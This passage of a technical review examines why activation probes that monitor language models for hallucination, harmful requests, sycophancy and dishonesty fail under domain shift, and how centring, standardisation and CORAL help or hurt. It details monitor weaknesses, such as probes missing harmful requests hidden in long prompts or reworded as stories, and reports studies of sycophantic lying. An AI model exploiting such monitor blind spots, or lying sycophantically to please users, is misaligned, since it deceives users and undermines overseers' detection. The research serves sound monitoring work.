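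The class direction changed just as much when only the author of the text changed. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 817 TruthfulQA examples, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. When the researchers applied the class direction from those answers to text the model had generated, AUROC fell to 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance with a sample this small. The cosine between the class directions for the two kinds of text was −0.095. Developers often train probes on text that the monitored model did not write (off-policy data), and this result suggests that such training can fail completely even on a familiar benchmark. However, the result comes from one model and one dataset, and Lee and colleagues limit all their conclusions about geometry to paired examples.

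### A transfer matrix for six kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied hallucinations in models' own answers. They asked five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions in each of six domains and counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not match the benchmark's answer. Their classifiers used the contributions of individual neurons, and a penalty limited them to a small set of neurons. Mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

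| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

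Transfer generally failed, except between law and science. On Mistral-7B, a classifier trained on legal questions reached 0.873 on science, and one trained on science reached 0.845 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains involve structured inference and that models make similar errors in them. The code results are weak evidence about transfer, because even classifiers trained on code barely worked on it.

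Some classifiers scored far below chance in a new domain. The lowest AUROC was 0.210, for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions with Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as a sign that the same neurons indicate errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The evidence for a stable reversal is weak, because the same transfer averages 0.508 across the five models and some test sets were tiny, with as few as 26 examples.

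The label may also explain part of the failure. In the financial domain, a "hallucination" is a wrong judgement about whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. If a model answers "positive" too often, its errors fall mostly on negative and neutral sentences. A classifier can then predict the errors by recognising those sentences, which would not help it in law or science.

### A general direction that narrow training misses

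A shared direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The probes also transferred to most of the existing honesty benchmarks, in which the model writes its own deceptive answers, for example about insider trading. Off-policy training therefore does not always prevent transfer, despite the pilot results of Lee and colleagues.

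The probes failed on two new datasets, with AUROC around 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer. The response counts as a lie if the model switches from its first answer to the user's. In the other dataset, the model is instructed to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. This reversal would be expected if the probe had learned literal truth, because true statements counted as lies in its training data.

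A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Some direction therefore separates honest from dishonest outputs across the datasets, but training on a narrow dataset was not enough to identify it. The researchers also removed the general directions, trained new probes on what remained, and found directions that work in only one domain. In a narrow training set, both general and specific directions predict the label, so the probe learns a mixture of the two. The developer cannot determine from unlabelled target data which part of the mixture to keep.

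The study also shows that an ordinary cosine can be a poor guide to transfer. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially in fewer than 100. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still produce nearly the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine between two probes A and B by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

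The correlation between the scores of the source-trained probe and the target's own probe on the test data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The near-perfect fit is largely expected, because a probe that closely tracks the target's own successful probe must also rank well. Developers cannot use this correlation as a label-free test, since training the target's own probe requires target labels. But the result does mean that low cosines between hallucination datasets do not prove on their own that transfer fails. The poor AUROC after adaptation is stronger evidence of failure on those datasets.

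### Probes that learn the dataset instead of the concept

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for malicious prompts detect harm. They used seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on the last layer's activation at the last token. All harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and all harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was 98.8% to 100% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but 0% to 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

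These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold on sets that contain only one class, so they do not directly show whether the ranking failed or only the threshold. The researchers also tested the probes on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. An offset common to all new prompts could not cause this in a probe that had separated the classes almost perfectly, because it would preserve the prompts' order. Separate offsets for Dolly and HarmBench could cause it, and so could a probe that never measured harm.

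Further experiments point to the second explanation. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then paraphrased them to change the phrasing as well, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words in harmless contexts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original task, usually above 95%.

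The training design makes such shortcuts easy because each class comes from its own dataset. Any feature that distinguishes Alpaca from ForbiddenQuestions, including length, phrasing and vocabulary, predicts the label as well as harm does. When asked directly, three of the monitored models classified 96.5% to 100% of the same kinds of prompts correctly, so they could recognize harm. The probes failed because the training data did not separate harm from the features that usually accompany it.

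A better training set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes. On held-out types of prompt, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC higher than the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers built by a different method, the advantage was 0.20 for one model but only 0.03 to 0.11 for the other three.

### Long inputs and the diluted signal

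The Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues failed in a way that can occur even when the class direction hardly moves. The researchers trained the probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request appears before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
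|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two probes learn their weights the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The second uses the highest value of a running average that gives most weight to the latest few tokens. Since it catches nearly all of the long attacks, the harmful tokens must still score high, but averaging over the whole prompt dilutes their scores. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens and each of its tokens scores 10 points above the rest, it raises the average by only about 0.01.

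In the pooled activation, the gap between the classes has shrunk almost to nothing, while differences between code repositories remain. No transformation of the pooled activation can reliably restore the gap, with or without labels. The solution is to combine the tokens differently, but the maximum token score rises with prompt length, because a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score high by accident. The researchers had set their thresholds on short data, where this effect is smaller. A developer could reset the threshold using unlabelled long traffic, as long as attacks are rare, but would then miss more of them.

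Training the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, on long prompts fixed its trouble with them, but at 22 times the training cost. A version that applies attention within windows of ten tokens performed nearly as well without any long training data. This version still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as natural parts of a story. Better pooling therefore solves the length problem but doesn't make the probe robust to new wording.

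### A correction that may have made the shift worse

Some researchers try to prevent shortcuts by removing surface features from the activations before training. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this on probes that predict whether a model's answer to a math problem is correct. The model solves a problem and then judges its own solution, and the probe reads activations from the judging step. They moved probes between two benchmarks, GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and MATH, which has harder ones.

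The researchers recorded seven surface features of each solution, such as its length, its number of digits and the size of the final answer. On the source data, they fitted a linear map B_S that predicts the activations F from these features X, and they trained the probe on what was left over, F − XB_S. This removes every linear trace of the seven features from the source data. If the best map for the target is B_T instead, the same correction leaves behind

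F_T − X_T B_S = (F_T − X_T B_T) + X_T (B_T − B_S).

The last term puts surface features back into the activations. It is zero only if these features relate to the activations the same way in both domains, or if the difference happens to cancel out.

| Model, moved from GSM8K to MATH | Probe trained on MATH | Transferred, uncorrected | Transferred, corrected | Transferred, surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
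| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.624 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.771 |

The middle and last columns give AUROC on MATH after training on GSM8K. The uncorrected probes scored 0.106 to 0.270 lower than uncorrected probes trained on MATH. The corrected probes scored 0.249 to 0.405 lower than corrected probes trained on MATH, and on Llama the ranking was slightly reversed.

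Gulati and Wunder say only that the correction may have worsened the shift. The two benchmarks also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and in the maximum length of its replies, so we can't attribute the drop to the dataset alone. Gulati and Wunder also fitted the corrected and uncorrected probes separately and did not test the difference between their losses. Another possible cause is that the correction removed some of the signal that was most stable across the two benchmarks, since the seven surface features alone transferred about as well as the uncorrected activations, or better (last column).

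A developer could refit the map on the target without knowing which answers are correct, because the map relates only surface features to activations. Refitting would remove the extra term in the equation, but it would not restore any useful signal that the correction had removed.

### Updating the monitored model

To test whether probes still work after a model is updated, Tsatsos took the probes trained on the four base models and applied them, without retraining, to two successors of each model: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The class direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Based on the rotation in the reasoning models, the transferred probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that newly trained probes can achieve, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions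 orthogonal to the probe's weights, which do not affect its scores.

The threshold transferred less well. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042 for these models, so the scores seem to have risen without much change in their order, as they would after an offset. A developer who checks only AUROC after an update would miss the increase in false positives.

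Model updates can disrupt other concepts more. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four types of true and false statement detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. The same training on the chat versions produced probes that reached 0.62 and 0.59. Each version had its own probes, so the drop reflects a greater distance inside the chat models between sycophantic lying and the kinds of falsehood used in training, rather than an outdated probe.

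### Why some probes hold up

McKenzie and colleagues showed that probes can transfer well. They trained probes on synthetic messages to detect high-stakes conversations, then tested them on outside datasets that included medical notes, conversations about mental health, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 on development data from four of these datasets, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same data to choose the best type of probe.

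The training data of McKenzie and colleagues differed sharply from those of Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o invented a wide range of situations, then wrote messages for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. Both classes came from this one process, so a message's source did not reveal its label. The researchers then ran a classifier based only on which words occur and removed examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". Ying and colleagues' success with joint training also supports the view that varied data help a probe find a general direction. Model size is a less likely explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters, and the probes of Wang and colleagues failed on models with 70 and 72 billion.

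The concept of high stakes may also transfer more easily than hallucination, because a conversation's stakes often follow from its subject, which the text states openly. Hallucination depends on how an answer relates to the facts, and two false answers about different subjects may have little in common besides being false. The labels were also unusually consistent, since GPT-4o supplied them for both the training and test data.

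The two studies also used different measures, which widens the contrast between them. One computed AUROC within each outside dataset, all of which contained both classes in equal numbers. This measure ignores any offset between that dataset and the training data. Wang and colleagues applied one fixed threshold to datasets with a single class, where an offset can directly change the error rate. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. But a probe that ranks examples well within every dataset may still need a different threshold for each, and setting those thresholds is the part of the problem that unlabelled data can most plausibly solve.

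## Standardising each domain with its own mean and variance

The simplest way to reset a threshold without labels is to give the source and target activations the same mean. Developers often match the spread of each feature too, where a feature is one of the numbers in the activation. Suppose feature j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ in the source, and mean μ′ⱼ and standard deviation σ′ⱼ in the target. The developer trains the probe on

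zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

and, in the target, feeds it

z′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μ′ⱼ) / σ′ⱼ.

Neither formula needs labels. Many probes already contain the first one, because an L2 penalty treats all weights alike and a feature with large values would otherwise dominate. The mistake is to store μⱼ and σⱼ with the probe and reuse them in the target. The average of the standardised target feature is then

(μ′ⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ,

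which is zero only if the mean has not moved. If the target adds an offset c to every activation, every score moves by the sum of wⱼcⱼ/σⱼ. With the target's own mean, the offset cancels, because (xⱼ + cⱼ) − (μⱼ + cⱼ) = xⱼ − μⱼ.

Tsatsos reused the base model's statistics when moving probes to successor models. Any offset between the models would therefore shift the scores, which may partly explain why the probes raised more false alarms on the reasoning models at almost the same AUROC.

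### One constant for every score

For a fixed linear probe with two classes, subtracting a vector m from the activations gives

w·(x − m) + b = (w·x + b) − w·m.

Centring changes every target score by the same amount, w·m, so the order of the scores and the AUROC within that target stay the same. It is therefore just a way to choose a threshold. It cannot correct a rotated class direction or a probe that learned tone instead of harm.

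The argument applies to only one target at a time. If a service centres its English and Korean traffic separately, the scores in each language shift by a different constant, so a Korean message can move above an English one in the combined ranking. The argument also assumes that the probe's weights stay fixed. If a developer centres several labelled datasets and then trains a new probe on all of them, the weights change and the ranking may improve or worsen.

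Rescaling can change how a probe ranks messages even if its weights are fixed. Dividing by the target standard deviation σ′ⱼ instead of the source standard deviation σⱼ changes the weight on the original feature from wⱼ/σⱼ to wⱼ/σ′ⱼ. For example, a probe might add two features that each have a standard deviation of 1 in the source. If message A has the values (2, 0) relative to the mean and message B has (0, 3), B scores higher. If the second feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the target, standardising halves B's score to 1.5, and A ranks first. The new ranking is better if an update to the monitored model doubled that feature for every input. But the old ranking may have been right if the feature varies more because live requests are more varied than the training set.

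Centring each domain on its own mean leaves differences in scale uncorrected. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals from a vision model's features. They rendered scenes in two visual styles and centred the features of each style on their own mean. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. Correlation ignores scale, much as AUROC ignores the threshold. R² is sensitive to scale, and it fell as low as −58.8 across styles because the features also differed in scale. Rescaling the probe's output using half of the target images raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, still far below the 0.82 within a style. Most of the remaining loss presumably comes from feature directions that changed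 between the styles, which neither centring nor rescaling corrects.

### A sycophancy probe without its persona prompts

The clearest test on a language model is in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), which studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers distinguished three modes: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval and giving way to avoid conflict. They put 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, each under four system prompts, three describing a persona with one of the modes and one neutral.

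Jain and colleagues then wrote 80 new scenarios without any persona, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral. In these, the motive came from the situation, such as a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or a hostile counterpart. They trained the probe, a logistic regression on 50 principal components, only on the persona data. They then applied it to the new scenarios twice, standardising once with the persona data's means and standard deviations and once with the new scenarios' own.

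| Layer | Three modes, source statistics (correct of 60) | Three modes, own statistics (correct of 60) | With neutral class, source statistics (correct of 80) | With neutral class, own statistics (correct of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21 | 27 | 20 | 31 |
| 18 | 21 | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| 22 | 27 | 49 | 21 | 40 |
| 26 | 20 | 39 | 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
| 34 | 21 | 38 | 21 | 28 |

At layer 22, standardising raised accuracy from 0.450 to 0.817 in the three-class test and from 0.263 to 0.500 in the four-class test. Guessing would score 0.333 and 0.25 respectively, or about 20 correct scenarios in either test. Several of the results with source statistics are exactly at chance. A large offset would explain this by making the probe give every scenario the same label, which scores exactly chance when the classes are balanced.

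These gains are consistent with the constant-score argument. A probe with several classes has separate weights for each class, so centring adds a different constant to each class's score and can change which class scores highest. For any two classes, centring alone shifts the difference between their scores by the same amount for every example within a domain, so the examples' ranking by that difference stays the same. The experiment changed means and standard deviations together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

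Standardising recovered only part of the signal. New probes trained on the persona-free scenarios reached 100% in cross-validation at layer 22, with either three or four classes. Jain and colleagues attribute the partial recovery to changes in the geometry of the modes, such as rotation, that removing an offset does not correct. The modes also transferred unequally, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.95 for warmth, 0.77 for conflict avoidance and 0.72 for flattery.

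The neutral class probably caused a further problem because its meaning changed. It was a neutral character under social pressure in the persona data, but a low-stakes factual exchange with no pressure in the new scenarios. This is conditional shift, which an offset common to all classes cannot describe.

Two features of the design favour the method. Layer 22 was the best of six layers on the same 60 test scenarios, which are few enough that the uncertainty around 0.817 is roughly ten points either way. More importantly, each class made up the same share of both datasets. The class means therefore had the same weights in both overall averages, and the difference between those averages was mostly the offset between the domains. In live traffic, the class proportions may differ from those in the training data.

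### Separate means in contrast-consistent search

Probing research had already used separate normalisation for a related purpose. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks, without labels, for a direction that encodes truth. The method answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe to give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to one. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word, so the researchers subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the mean "No" activation from the "No" versions. They also adjusted the scale, but found this less essential.

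When Burns and colleagues tested a probe on another dataset, they normalised that dataset separately. Probes trained on Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on other datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They had balanced the labels in every dataset, which matters for the same reason as in the sycophancy study. Suppose the "Yes" version is true for a share π of questions, and the two versions differ by δ when it is true and by −δ when it is false. After centring, these differences become 2(1 − π)δ and −2πδ. When π is one half, they are equally far from zero. If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", they are 0.2δ and −1.8δ, so the larger group is almost on the boundary at zero.

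A single mean per dataset can also be too coarse. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) appended one of two random words to each movie-review prompt. An unsupervised probe then mostly detected the random word instead of the review's sentiment, and its accuracy on Mistral-7B was 0.53. Grouping similar prompts and normalising each group separately raised it to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. The paper grouped prompts by averaging each one's activations for a true and a false answer, which cancels out the difference between the two. Ordinary traffic doesn't come in such pairs, so if a developer clusters raw messages, the harmful ones may form their own cluster, and centring it would erase the difference the probe depends on.

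### When harm becomes rare

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless messages and 4 for harmful ones. Half of the source messages are harmful, so the source mean is 2, and the developer sets the threshold there. The probe flags 2.3% of harmless messages and misses 2.3% of harmful ones.

In the target, only 1% of messages are harmful and nothing else has changed, so the old threshold is still right. But the target mean is 0.04, which is 1.96 lower than the source mean, and centring adds this difference to every score as if it were an offset. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.04, and the probe now flags 48% of harmless messages. In a million messages, false alarms rise from about 22,500 to 479,000, while the number of harmful messages caught rises only from 9,770 to nearly all 10,000. AUROC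 stays at 0.998.

| Harmful share of target | Effective threshold after centring | False positive rate | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.02% | 34% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 34% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 48% | 0.004% |

If the source threshold is at the source mean, centring moves the effective threshold to the target mean. When harm is rare, that mean is close to the harmless average, so the probe flags about half of the traffic however well it separates the classes. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because the centred threshold is zero and scaling leaves it there. A stricter source threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages, but centring moves it to 0.37, where it flags 36% of them.

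In general, let D be the gap between the class means, π_S and π_T the harmful shares in the source and target, and c the true offset in the scores. The threshold should move by c, but centring moves it by

c + (π_T − π_S)D.

In the example, the second term is −1.96, so centring moves the threshold closer to its correct position only if the true offset is larger than 1.96 standard deviations in either direction.

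The same failure occurs in image classifiers, many of which standardise their internal features with averages from the training set. A common adaptation method recomputes those averages on the target images. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) found that this raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the target contained only one of the ten classes, accuracy fell below 50%. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) found a larger drop on uncorrupted images, where a network with 95.0% accuracy lost 75.1 percentage points on batches from a single class.

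Single-class batches would be an extreme case in live traffic, but they are common in safety research. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their probes on sets such as HarmBench that contain only harmful prompts. If a probe's threshold is at the source mean, centring such a set on its own mean would make the probe flag about half of the prompts, regardless of their content.

A change in the mix of topics can cause misclassifications even when the base rate is constant. In an example from Burns and Steinhardt, one class has two equal clusters of scores, around −9 and −1, and the threshold is 0. When the lower cluster grows to three quarters of the class, the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Restoring the old mean moves the upper cluster from −1 to 1, across the threshold. For a safety probe, the lower cluster could be cooking questions and the upper one harmless questions about network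 security. A larger share of cooking questions would then cause false alarms on the security questions.

### Choosing a better reference

When harm is known to be rare in the target, one remedy is to leave the harmful examples out of the source mean. This requires no new data because the developer already has the source labels. In the worked example, the harmless source mean is 0 and the mean of all target traffic is 0.04, so the threshold moves from 2 to 2.04 and the false positive rate is 2.1% instead of 48%. The remedy works less well during a wave of attacks. If the harmful share rises to 20%, the attacks raise the target mean, the threshold moves to 2.8, and the probe misses 12% of harmful messages instead of 2.3%.

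Centring both domains on traffic known to be harmless avoids this, because the share of harmful messages no longer affects either mean. The two harmless samples should differ only in the shift to be removed. When the monitored model or its system prompt changes, for example, the developer can run the same harmless prompts through the old and new versions. Matching the samples is harder when the users change, because curated prompts may not represent real requests well. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds set on harmless Dolly prompts flagged far more of real users' harmless prompts than intended.

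The developer could also estimate the target's base rate and reweight the source classes to match it before computing the source mean. Vianna and colleagues instead updated only the features whose averages depend little on class. They measured this dependence on labelled source images and weighted it by an estimate of the target's class mix. On uncorrupted single-class batches, this reduced the accuracy loss from 75.1 points to 8.0. On the most heavily corrupted single-class batches, accuracy was 3.8 points higher than without adaptation. The same idea could work for a linear probe, since a change in the base rate barely moves the mean of a feature whose average is similar across classes. It would not correct any offset in the features that separate the classes.

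With enough known-harmless target traffic, a two-class probe doesn't need centring, because the developer can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless scores and get a false positive rate of about 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Centring requires less data, because the mean of 100 scores is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas their 99th percentile depends on the top one or two messages.

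Harmless traffic shows only how harmless messages shifted. If only the scores of harmful messages fall, both methods keep the false positive rate steady, but the probe misses more harmful messages.

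## Covariance alignment (CORAL)

Standardising handles each feature separately, so two domains can have the same mean and standard deviation for every feature and still differ in how the features vary together. For example, a feature that responds to code and one that responds to blunt wording might be uncorrelated in the training set but rise together in live traffic if programmers there write bluntly. A covariance matrix records these relationships. Its entry for features j and k is the average product of their deviations from their means, so its diagonal holds the variances. Correlation alignment (CORAL) transforms the source activations so that their covariance matrix matches the target's.

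### Whitening and recolouring

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, introduced the method for classifiers of images and product reviews. It has five steps:

1. Standardise the features within each domain.
2. Compute both covariance matrices and add a constant λ to every diagonal entry, which makes them invertible. Call the results C_S and C_T. The paper sets λ to 1.
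3. Whiten the source by multiplying each source activation by C_S^(−1/2). This removes the correlations and evens out the variances.
4. Recolour the source by multiplying the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives it the target's variances and correlations.
5. Train an ordinary classifier on the transformed source activations and their original labels, then apply it to the standardised target activations.

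Here C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is C. It keeps the main axes of C but replaces the variance along each with the standard deviation. The two multiplications combine into one matrix,

A = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2),

and the covariance after the transformation is A C_S Aᵀ = C_T, as intended. No step before the last uses labels. With 795 source images, 2,817 target images and 4,096 features, the whole transformation took less than a minute on a laptop.

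### Changing the weights instead of the data

A developer who already has a linear probe can skip the retraining. The adapted probe should give each transformed source activation Ax the score that the old probe gave x, so its weights w* must satisfy w*·Ax = w·x for every x. The solution is

w* = (A⁻¹)ᵀ w = C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(1/2) w.

Applying the transformed weights w* = C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(1/2) w to a target activation u is the same as moving u into the source's coordinates, C_S^(1/2) C_T^(−1/2) u, and applying the old weights w. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) recommends transforming the weights when there are few classifiers and many high-dimensional target examples, as with a probe on live traffic. The developer only has to store the vector C_S^(1/2) w and can recompute w* whenever the traffic's covariance changes.

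Without a penalty, retraining logistic regression on the transformed data would also give w*, because the logistic loss depends only on the scores. With an L2 penalty, the result can differ because retraining penalises ‖w*‖² instead of ‖w‖². This penalises weight along a direction less if the target varies more along it than the source does, and more if the target varies less. Sun and colleagues found that moving the source to the target works better than the reverse, and suggest that this is because the classifier then learns from the target's structure as well as the source's labels. For a linear probe, that structure can affect the weights only through the penalty.

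*Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) instead adds the squared difference between the two covariance matrices to a neural network's training loss, so that the network learns features with similar covariances in both domains. This does not suit a probe on a frozen model, because it would change the weights of the language model that the probe is supposed to monitor.

### A stretch and a rotation

Suppose there are two features, the source covariance is the identity matrix, and λ is zero. The target activations are the source activations stretched threefold along the first axis. The target covariance is then diag(9, 1), with square root diag(3, 1), so CORAL correctly stretches the source by a factor of 3 along that axis. With λ = 1, the factor would be only √(10/2), or about 2.2.

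Standardising would also repair this change, because the change affects a single feature. Standardising would not repair a threefold stretch along the diagonal between the two features. That stretch gives each feature a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 4, so dividing by the standard deviations leaves a correlation of 0.8. CORAL again recovers the exact map, a matrix with diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1.

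Now suppose the target activations are instead the source activations rotated by 90°. The covariance is still the identity, so CORAL leaves the source unchanged. If the classes differ along the first axis in the source, they differ along the second in the target, but the probe still uses the first. For example, suppose the classes are equally common, have means 1.6 apart, and each have a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives the required total variance of 1 along the class direction. The probe's AUROC then drops from 0.97 on the source to 0.5 on the target.

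Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so rotating them usually changes the covariance. CORAL can still produce the wrong map, because many maps give the same covariance. In two dimensions, if the standard deviations along the axes are 3 and 1, a 90° rotation swaps them. CORAL matches the new covariance by dividing the first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the second by 3, which leaves the class direction on the wrong axis.

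After a smaller rotation, CORAL can help or hurt. The table shows a 30° rotation with the same standard deviations and classes 2.5 standard deviations apart. The covariances exclude the gap between the classes to isolate the effect of the rotation.

| Class direction in the source | AUROC in source | AUROC in target, old probe | AUROC in target, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the axis with standard deviation 1 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
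| Along the axis with standard deviation 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the rotation mixes high-variance noise into the old probe's scores, and CORAL reduces the weight on that noise. In both rows, the class directions in the whitened source and target remain 30° apart. In general, after a rotation by θ, CORAL keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. The class directions that Lee and colleagues measured for different hallucination datasets were 82° to 84° apart. Even if the whole cloud of activations had rotated by that angle, CORAL would keep only about 12% of the separation.

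### Millions of entries to estimate

A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries to estimate. With n examples, the sample covariance has rank at most n − 1. If n is no larger than the number of features, the matrix is singular, so the inverse square root in the whitening step does not exist. The 795 source images in the example above span at most 794 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,302 directions with zero sample variance. A probe's training set can be even smaller, such as the 450 prompts Tsatsos used.

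Having more examples than features makes the matrix invertible but not accurate. Suppose two domains have the same covariance, so that CORAL should do nothing. Sampling error still makes the two estimates differ, and CORAL treats the difference as a shift. For normally distributed activations and λ = 0, random matrix theory predicts the range of false stretching for large samples:

| Features | Examples per domain | Smallest and largest stretch |
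|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.45 to 2.2 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.75 to 1.3 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 0.84 to 1.2 |
| 64 | 16,384 | 0.92 to 1.1 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.69 to 1.4 |

Target traffic is plentiful, so the amount of source data usually limits the covariance estimates. Estimating the source covariance doesn't require labels either, so a developer who generated the training texts with a language model can generate more without labelling them.

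Shrinkage reduces the error by pulling every estimated variance towards the average. The standardised features have an average variance of 1, so adding λI with λ = 1 has the same effect as replacing the covariance C with ½C + ½I, since the factor of 2 cancels between whitening and recolouring. If the true covariance is the identity, this limits the false stretch in the table's first row to between 0.62 and 1.6. It also weakens the correction of real changes, as in the example where a threefold stretch became 2.2. Sun and colleagues found almost the same accuracy for every λ from 0 to 1 on two shifts between image datasets. However, the right λ depends on the units, and λ = 1 would far outweigh the covariance of unstandardised activations whose variances are around 0.01.

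Another solution is to first reduce the dimension of the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. With 64 components, the covariance matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries to estimate. But PCA ignores labels and can discard the class signal, which accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hallucination data.

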